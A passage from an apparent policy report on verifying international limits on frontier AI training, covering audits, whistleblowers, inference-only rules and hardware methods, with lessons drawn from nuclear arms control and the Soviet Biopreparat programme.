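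Under these accounts, the public sees percentages and short descriptions, while the auditor sees code, data and many transcripts. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no transcripts, so auditors would know less about their use. An American company might accept an American auditor, but whole-lab inspection would show similar records to a rival government, which is a much larger concession.

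Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the accounts first under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial reports, where a false statement can bring serious penalties. Those penalties would give executives a strong reason to check their own figures, but would do little to deter a company whose government had ordered it to cheat. An international agreement would therefore have to combine the accounts with evidence that the government could not easily falsify.

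### What staff can add

People who work at a data centre or AI company can supply some of that evidence. When a sensor shows only that chips are generating text, an engineer may know that the text is for training another model. Staff may also know why a cluster seems slow or whether a project described as safety work has another purpose.

Whistleblowing and interviews require little new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting staff report in private and only on specified subjects, which would limit the loss of trade secrets. How well these methods work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are to the violator. A few trusted people could hide a small job inside a large company, but a frontier run would normally involve many more. Interviewers might one day use better lie detectors, but governments could abuse those against their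 own citizens. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, but a government may be reluctant to reveal how it got the evidence, and third parties may not believe its claims.

### Should the rule allow only inference?

Researchers disagree about whether to start with a simpler rule that lets declared chips run approved models but not train anything. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips do only permitted inference from checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

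A ban on all training spares inspectors from deciding whether a particular run is dangerous, because any sign of training is a violation. They need a list of approved models and a way to confirm that each answer came from one of them. Kimpson's monitor works this way, treating only idling and inference as normal. *AI 2040* recommends checking inference first and adding verified training later.

The simpler rule could still fail if developers secretly used permitted inference for reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that developers could probably get around the existing prototypes, because these leave too much computing and communication unexplained. Stricter measures, such as accounting for more than 95% of all computation or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, could probably delay forbidden training by at least a year if governments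 began early enough. That estimate is a judgement, and some of the measures are far from ready. In one early test, engineers needed about 24 hours to wipe a single rack of servers and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

Lui thinks work on inference has some use, but warns against putting most of the field's money and political effort into it. For example, MIRI's draft and Plan A would both allow some training, so neither could operate for long if inspectors could check only inference. A complete ban on training would stop companies from retraining models to fix dangerous faults, and it would cost them more, so governments might be less willing to accept it.

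To check training directly, inspectors would have to confirm the run's size, code and data, since a small run can still use a forbidden method. They could repeat parts of the run on trusted machines, but they would see, or have to protect, the methods that companies most want to keep secret. Checking inference first makes sense for a short emergency halt. An agreement meant to last for years would need checks on both inference and training, and because training is harder to check, research on checking it would have to begin before the halt.

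### What could start now

Governments could use the least technical methods immediately. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras, interview staff and receive reports from whistleblowers. As in MIRI's draft, they could also require owners to switch off any chips whose work the inspectors couldn't check. Most of the verification devices are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Verification technology would let operators switch them back on.

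| Method | What the other side could learn | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, switching chips off | Where the chips are and whether they are on | Now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff reveal, within agreed limits | Now |
| Audited accounts | Code, data and logs, if the auditor is foreign | Soon at willing companies; untested between states |
| Limits on data links | Very little | Minor changes to existing equipment |
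| Current sensors | Very little | After trials in working data centres |
| Network taps and secure processors | Only the result, if the device is secure | At least one version could take under two years to develop |
| Repeating work | The model, unless the trusted cluster protects it | Once both sides have built a cluster they trust |
| Features built into chips | Very little, if they resist tampering | Years, and perhaps new chips |
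| Proofs of inference | Nothing about the parameters | Small samples now; proofs of all work need far lower costs |

The two-year estimate dates from November 2024, so governments might have had one kind of secure processor by now if they had paid for the work then. Interest has grown since. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop in May 2026 (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a public working draft, describes a complete system for rival states that is meant to protect secrets and fit existing data centres. It was published partly so that engineers and policy experts would point out its mistakes.

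The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more optimistic in 2025, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things governments could verify immediately or in the near future. That is reasonable for the amount, at least at declared sites, but allocation is much harder to check when the owner is determined to deceive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that a government could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress, and recommends trials in which experts try to defeat them. AI companies could host such trials before any treaty exists.

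## What nuclear arms control shows about inspection and cheating

American and Soviet officials spent decades bargaining over what inspectors could see at each other's most sensitive sites. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that this history can help people who design checks on AI, but that they often treat two systems with different purposes as one.

Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. They compare the country's accounts with their own measurements and leave cameras and seals in place. They try to notice quickly if a "significant quantity" goes missing. This is roughly enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium).

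Arms control between rivals checks whether each side is keeping to an agreed limit, but the methods vary widely. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side sent inspectors into the other's bases, while the network that detects nuclear tests works entirely from a distance.

A cap on training runs would serve the same purpose as arms control, since two rivals would be limiting each other. But the daily work would look more like nuclear safeguards, because inspectors would be accounting for equipment spread through a civilian industry. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews each of the IAEA's methods to see which could be used for AI.

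The combination would require more of the great powers than either system has. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA, and none has accepted a full count of its nuclear material. MIRI's draft and Plan A would both require a nearly full count of American and Chinese chips.

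### The test ban of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Each country later carried out hundreds more underground tests.

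An invented example shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose 50 tremors a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test. With seven visits, the chance is 55%. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but they would not have caught every cheat with either number of visits. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, adopts the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's point that instruments cannot determine how much verification is "adequate". Governments decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of the ban emphasized that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on guesses about geology and digging, and each side chose the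 guesses that supported its position.

A later treaty is closer to a compute threshold. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. They estimated each other's explosions from a distance with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock, and is about 0.35 higher at the main Soviet test site than in Nevada because the ground there carries seismic waves better. Using the Nevada value for Soviet tests overestimated their yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 440. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists attributed the high estimates to the rock. Inspectors who estimated the size of a training run from a building's power use would have a similar problem, because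 they would have to assume how efficient the chips were.

Joint measurements helped to end the dispute. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet explosion from a cable buried close to it, and Soviet scientists did the same for an American explosion in Nevada. The two governments then agreed on inspection rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after they signed it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this experiment as a case where technical cooperation helped arms control, and suggests that verification methods are one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together.

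Panda and McKeon conclude that politics, both domestic and international, has limited nuclear verification more than technology has. An international group of scientists worked for two decades on a monitoring system for a complete test ban, and in 2006 the system detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. But the US Senate had rejected the ban in 1999, and it has never come into force.

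### Missiles, warheads and factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) gives it as an example of new verification methods making an agreement possible. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in total by 1991. Each country could also inspect the other's sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and fewer later.

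For thirteen years American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The factory made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but the missile had a first stage much like a banned missile's. The inspectors could therefore X-ray part of a missile in its canister as it left the gate, which let them tell the two apart without seeing the whole design.

The inspections at the Votkinsk missile plant are an encouraging precedent for checking AI chips, because inspectors could separate permitted from forbidden products at a working plant without learning everything about either. But the method relied on every missile having to leave through a gate. A trained model can leave a data centre on a few disks, and by then the forbidden training is already finished.

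The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. It is hard to say whether continuing the inspections would have helped, since they covered declared sites and the missile could have come from elsewhere.

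The START treaty of 1991 and New START, which took effect in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. An inspector arriving at a base could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

These treaties are exceptional in how intensively they are verified. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, scores treaties by the intensity of their verification. START I, New START and INF all score between 53 and 59. The Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew cameras over each other's territory, scores 36, and a treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed scores 14. Where a treaty's score doesn't match the danger of the weapons it covers, the politics of the negotiation explain the score better.

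New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia had refused to let inspections resume in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the lack of a replacement to the war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal is large enough now that China is building up its own. All three countries are modernising their arsenals, and Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that they want to deploy more strategic weapons. So the most intensive inspections that rivals have ever accepted lasted about three decades, with gaps, and stopped when relations broke down. Washington's main complaint about New START was that Russia had shut out the inspectors, and it did not claim to have found a large hidden arsenal.

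The Soviet Union broke some nuclear arms limits and kept others. It violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the borders where the treaty allowed such radars. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. It also destroyed the missiles it had promised to destroy under the INF Treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on AI limits as the Soviet Union did on nuclear ones. But Soviet leaders seem to have kept fairly well to limits the Americans could check, so their record is a stronger argument for inspection than against an agreement.

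### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that arms control is rare because assurance conflicts with security. A state needs to see enough of its rival to know that the rival is complying, but the same access lets it see weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is worst when satellites and spies cannot verify compliance and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

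In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A few weeks earlier, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, and some of their targets belonged to the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. Even a government that was hiding nothing would have had reason to dislike those inspectors.

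The game described earlier can show how this blocks a deal. In that game, a joint pause was worth 50 to each country, winning the race was worth 100, and being caught cheating was worth 20, so inspectors needed at least a 63% chance of catching a cheat. If an open race is worth 35, neither country will accept inspections that expose enough secrets to reduce its payoff by more than 15. The figures below are invented.

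| What the other side receives | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | 50% | 5 |
| Chip counts and work logs | 80% | 20 |
| Chip counts, studied with stronger AI | 75% | 18 |
| Chip counts, through a device that hides everything else | 75% | 10 |

Only the last arrangement passes both tests. Chip counts alone miss too much, and work logs give away too much.

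The third row illustrates Daley's main claim, that better analysis can make agreement harder. Daley accepts that AI will let inspectors learn more from less intrusive data, but the same analysis would also reveal information the data was never meant to show. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also worry about what future systems will find in records it hands over today, so it shares less. That leaves the other side less certain, and politicians on that side who dislike the agreement demand more access.

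The strength of this effect is unclear. Daley gives no measurements, and the INF and START inspections worked even though both sides had good intelligence agencies. The worry is most serious for detailed logs and least serious for a simple count of chips. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means the inspected country can check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers are trying to achieve this with closed devices and trusted clusters, but Daley considers it unproven that any of these could withstand an attack by a state.

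### A warning instead of a limit

Daley also suggests a less demanding agreement, which might be called reciprocal warning. The United States and China could continue training, but they would declare every run above a set size in advance and let monitors follow it. A joint technical body would compare records from laboratories and cloud companies with lists of chips, and ask for access when it found a discrepancy.

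The two countries might want this if each feared being surprised more than it valued surprising the other. Daley thinks that is most likely when neither can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A leader that thought its lead could become permanent and decisive would lose by giving warning, so it would probably not take part.

Nuclear arms control has modest agreements of this kind, and they have lasted longer than the ambitious ones. The United States and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, and Russia said it would keep doing so when it suspended New START. China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal, but it gave the United States notice of a missile test over the Pacific in 2024.

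Reciprocal warning would also reduce the temptation to cheat, because a state that wanted a large model could declare the training run. Only a state that wanted to keep the model secret would still need hidden chips. But people who want a limit think the models themselves are dangerous, and a declared model could be as dangerous as a hidden one. For them, reciprocal warning would be useful mainly as practice and as a way to get chips counted before states agree on a limit.

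### Three hidden programmes

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all hid nuclear work while they belonged to the NPT and owed the IAEA an account of their material.

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They looked only at the buildings and material Iraq had declared, and reported nothing wrong. Satellites had photographed a plant at Tarmiya, but analysts did not recognise its purpose. It was meant for calutrons, huge electromagnets that the Manhattan Project had used and nobody expected a country to try again.

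Iraq's nuclear programme stayed hidden for about nine years. It came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let inspectors go anywhere. A defector told American officials about the calutrons, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites.

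The inspectors then dismantled the programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets its inspectors visit undeclared sites and ask about factories and imports as well as nuclear material. Iraq's earlier deception also made its later denials hard to believe. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that the programme had restarted, but the United States invaded, partly because it believed that it had. Searches after the invasion found no active programme.

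North Korea kept secret how much plutonium came out of its reactor at Yongbyon, though the reactor itself was never much of a secret. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the waste, and the mix of isotopes showed that workers had separated plutonium on several occasions over about three years. Satellite pictures showed what appeared to be two undeclared waste stores. The IAEA asked to see them in February 1993, and within weeks North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

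A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactor. North Korea then got centrifuges, which enrich uranium, through a Pakistani network, and American officials confronted it about them in 2002. It expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. Yongbyon was perhaps the most closely watched site in the country, but workers had installed the centrifuges inside an existing building there, apparently in about a year and a half.

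Iran started centrifuge research in 1985 and began building a large enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. An exile group revealed the plant in August 2002, after the research had been hidden from the public for about seventeen years and the construction for about two. A smaller plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, stayed secret for about three years. Western intelligence agencies had found it by 2009, and Iran told the IAEA about it days before the American, French and British leaders announced it publicly.

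Sanctions and sabotage followed, and then a 2015 agreement capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. American and Israeli aircraft bombed the plants in June 2025, and another round of strikes began on 28 February 2026 (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). By November, according to Perry World House, these efforts had still not destroyed the programme or forced Iran to give it up.

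In these cases, secret plants came to light because people talked, intelligence agencies found them, or the government itself chose to reveal them. Routine visits to declared sites exposed none of them. The inspectors' clearest success was in North Korea, where laboratory samples showed that the account given of a known site was false. This suggests that informants and intelligence would matter more for finding a hidden AI cluster than monitors in declared data centres.

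These are also only the programmes that came to light. Intelligence agencies both overestimate and underestimate weapons programmes, as Iraq shows. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a 1949 American report that estimated the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report. But the article also points out that most countries that could have built bombs chose not to, so secret programmes have been rare.

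### Uranium and chips

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both need something scarce. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares chips to enriched uranium and plutonium, and estimates that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, while plutonium has to be measured. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms of it a year. If measurements are off by 1%, inspectors cannot account for 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. However, a stolen model can be copied without using anything up and runs on chips that anyone can buy, whereas a stolen bomb design is useless without the uranium or plutonium.

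Nuclear work leaves longer-lasting traces than AI training. Particles of enriched uranium can stay on a wall for years, and in 2003 swabs from Iranian centrifuge parts revealed highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. A training run leaves no comparable trace once the operator has wiped the disks. While it is under way, however, a frontier run is much easier to detect than a centrifuge hall, which is compact and needs little power. Iran's Fordow enrichment plant fit inside a mountain with more than enough cooling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be very hard to build underground because it gives off 160 megawatts of heat.

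Civilian and prohibited uses are harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to 5% or less, which cannot explode, so a plant making 90% material has crossed a visible line. According to the Bulletin's article, the comparison breaks down here because no such line separates civilian from military AI. The same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day.

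How long a cheat needs depends on what it already has. For enrichment the calculation resembles the one for training runs:

time = work / (N × capacity)

N is the number of centrifuges. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units, and a basic Iranian centrifuge does about one unit a year. The table shows roughly how long 3,000 such centrifuges, the number Iran planned for Fordow, would take to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

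| Starting material | Work still needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 units | 20 months |
| Reactor fuel, 3.5% enriched | 1,350 units | 5 months |
| 60% enriched uranium | 56 units | 1 week |

Making a weapon from the uranium takes further months. Most of the enrichment is done by the time uranium is fit for a reactor, so the 2015 agreement limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. These limits raised its breakout time from a few months to about a year. An existing AI model resembles such a stock because much of the computation is already done. A state that broke out of an agreement with its data centres intact could start from that model at once and would have no separate weapon to build at the end.

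A secret project also has to stay hidden long enough to finish. Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program for nine years and still had no bomb. A covert AI project that needed three or four years could have finished well within that time.

Perhaps the most important difference is how much a cheater gains from what it hides. By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so both could accept rough equality, and small counting errors hardly mattered. A hundred hidden warheads would have added about 6% to the 1,550 that New START allowed, but in a world with no other nuclear weapons they might have decided a war. A cluster that inspectors missed would be more like those extra warheads under Plan A, but more like the world's only warheads under MIRI's much lower ceiling.

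Daley doubts that rivals would accept equality in AI if they thought the winner could keep a monopoly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. AI therefore has no natural equivalent of the significant quantity, so negotiators would have to pick a number of FLOP and keep lowering it.

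### How much of the experience carries over

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with preparation, the difficulties of checking large training runs could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Most importantly, engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they want to. The INF and test-ban cases support this advice, since technical work in both made new political choices possible. The study's conclusion assumes that inspectors get access, which governments have usually refused.

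Ankit Panda is more sceptical about the comparison as a whole. In a podcast with Christopher LaRoche, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, he asks why the leaders of AI companies are so fond of nuclear analogies for such a different technology. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first, as it did with nuclear weapons. The argument for this order is persuasive, because a government without a register of its own large clusters cannot promise another government that it has declared them all. But domestic rules do little to reduce the fear that a rival will keep developing AI, and that fear is one of the main reasons the rules are weak.

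American and Chinese researchers have begun to study the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could check and how far those checks could go. They start by turning broad aims into specific, testable claims. They then describe three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they expect to complement each other. They also want research on verification that both sides can trust, and they note that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

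In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for doing this in Beijing. The exchange ended soon afterwards, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

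## What biological arms control shows about hidden research

Biological weapons require no material as scarce as the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors can look for, so the treaty that bans them is the nearest precedent for a limit on AI that could not rely on counting chips. The Soviet Union violated this treaty with an enormous secret programme, the largest known test of whether a state can hide research. Other countries did not learn the programme's scale for more than fifteen years.

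### A treaty without inspectors

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The convention provides for no inspections, and no organisation checks whether members comply. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused may have a veto there, as the Soviet Union did.

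Verification is hard mainly because peaceful and hostile work look alike. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment, microbes and training as weapon makers, so the treaty bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), objects that this makes the definition depend on whether the owner's lawyers can think of an excuse for having the agents. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, have agreed lists of substances and threshold amounts.

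Inspectors also learn little from measuring quantities of microbes. A missing 8 kilograms of plutonium worries nuclear inspectors, but a government can grow a large stock of microbes from a tiny sample. It can destroy the stock before inspectors arrive and grow another after they leave, so even a surprise visit may find nothing. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos, who concludes that nobody can verify this treaty as accurately as a nuclear one.

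### Biopreparat

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and did so. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and became one of its three custodians, but Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to expand their own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision partly to Soviet biologists. Their field had fallen behind the West's, and they used the military's interest to bring in genetic engineering.

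Distrust also played a part. Christopher Davis, who had studied the programme for British defence intelligence, writes in *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) that Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up such weapons. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to convince them that it had.

In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology business. According to Davis, it had 52 sites and at its height probably employed at least 50,000 people. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defence's own laboratories employed perhaps another 15,000. Together the two systems employed about half as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Plagued by Errors* describes how the programme could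 also draw on a network of more than 80 public health facilities that controlled plague and other diseases.

Biopreparat could operate its buildings and employ most of its staff openly because it had an innocent explanation for both. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's own managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and the official documents are still classified. Few people abroad were looking for the programme after the treaty, when Western governments closed intelligence desks and let their specialists retire.

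### An outbreak and two defectors

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million, began dying of anthrax. Workers at a military plant there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it before the machines started again. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true numbers are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

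American officials asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Several prominent American scientists found this plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible and foreign scientists were able to visit. They found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Dozens of people had died in a large city, and other governments had grounds for suspicion within a year, but they had no proof until thirteen years after the deaths.

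Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* credits two insiders who defected with revealing the programme's full extent. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team secretly visited some Biopreparat sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director who later took the name Ken Alibek, joined a return visit to American sites that December. He concluded that the American programme had ended, and he moved to the United States the following year.

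In 1992 Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites. David Franz, an American participant, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that negotiators in Moscow in 1994 bargained over how many laboratories each side could see, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. He thought the Americans had tried too hard to extract confessions and should have brought more scientists.

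Russia never opened three of its military laboratories, Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits, called the agreement a significant achievement because it produced evidence of Soviet violations. But he said it "failed dramatically" because Russia did not fully acknowledge what it had done. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have again called the Soviet programme purely defensive.

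### How 65,000 people kept a secret

Biopreparat is strong evidence against the claim that a large project soon leaks, which is one part of the argument that secrecy would hold back a covert AI project. The earlier illustrations assumed that each member had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the project in any year. At that rate, 65,000 people would produce about 65 exposures a year, but roughly sixteen years passed between Biopreparat's founding and Pasechnik's defection.

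If the workforce averaged half its peak size over that time, it worked about 520,000 person-years before the first decisive disclosure, which suggests a rate of roughly one decisive disclosure per 500,000 person-years. At that rate, a covert AI team of 1,000 would have a 0.2% chance of exposure each year, compared with 63% under the earlier assumption.

A rate estimated from one defection is very uncertain, and the real one could be several times higher or lower. Soviet conditions also favoured secrecy. Citizens could rarely travel abroad, and many employees worked in workshops or cover operations and knew little about the program's purpose. Chinese AI researchers travel more and have foreign colleagues, but their government also has far better surveillance tools than the Soviets had. Inspectors should probably expect leaks from an authoritarian state to be much rarer than the one-in-a-thousand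 figure implies.

A secret project's cover story matters as much as its size. A Chinese company that trained permitted models in public could give an innocent explanation for its staff and equipment, as Biopreparat did. It would also have less need to cut its researchers off from foreign science, since they could attend conferences as employees of a lawful business.

### What secrecy cost the programmes

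The best evidence on the other side comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she argues that success depends on how a programme organises its work as well as on information and trained people, and that secrecy tends to make the organisation worse.

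Her argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives an example from physics. Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories could not match, and some Westerners suspected them of inventing the results. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed that the method worked better if the experimenter greased a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British team still needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

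People pass on skills like this by working side by side, often for months. Dividing a program into compartments makes this harder, because a scientist with a problem may not know that someone in another building has solved it.

The Soviet institute Vector shows how long such learning can take. Its founders recruited excellent virologists from civilian science in Novosibirsk, and experts from an older weapons laboratory trained them. The recruits still needed about five years to learn the work. Former American weapons scientists, who had started without experienced teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

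After 1972 the Soviet programme also had to hide from the rest of the world. In her reply to the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the programme spent the next twenty years and enormous sums without producing a weapon based on genetically engineered microbes. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility, laboratories sometimes falsified results, and one institute's success often did not spread to the others.

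Iraq's smaller programme had similar problems. The government replaced competent scientists with people it trusted, and some of the experts who remained had trained in the wrong fields. In South Africa, the head of a secret programme put a loyal dentist in charge of one of its facilities. A lawful laboratory can appoint bad managers too, but outsiders are more likely to notice.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, failed completely with biological weapons. It had money and facilities but few members with relevant training. When it moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, it lost some of its practical knowledge. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually wondered whether American warnings that such weapons were easy to develop had been a trick to waste terrorists' time.

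### How much of the failure was due to secrecy

These cases support the claim that secrecy makes research less productive, but they do not show by how much. The Soviet programme also suffered from central planning, shortages and political interference, which damaged plenty of Soviet work that was not secret. Hymans suggests that the programme, though badly organised, may have achieved results partly because its size and fragmentation gave scientists room to avoid interference from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that some directors worked around the system, but their successes did not spread.

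The American programme complicates her argument about secrecy. It was legal at the time and could recruit from Harvard and MIT, yet she judges that after nearly three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the military's needs. Its managers were disorganised and its political support was weak. If a lawful programme in an open society also fell short, secrecy can explain only part of the Soviet failure.

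People who have studied the programmes also disagree about how badly they failed. Davis wrote in 1999 that Soviet work on genetically engineered microbes had been "very successful" and that missiles with biological warheads were ready before 1985. A later history drew on many more interviews and found no evidence that one widely reported missile system was ever finished or tested, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. On Iraq, Davis reports that the government had filled about 25 missile warheads and 160 bombs by the end of 1990. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the programme as a failure because, by her standard, a successful programme must produce a weapon that can cause mass casualties in use.

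The choice of standard matters for AI as well. Hymans points out that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town, even though the programme was still years from the weapon it was meant to produce. A covert AI project could likewise fall well short of its goals and still produce something dangerous.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's policy conclusion is more encouraging for a limit on AI. She thinks the Convention did real good even without inspectors, because it drove the remaining programmes underground, where they worked less well. She would add inspections partly to disrupt these programmes further, since a project loses knowledge each time it has to move or disperse its teams.

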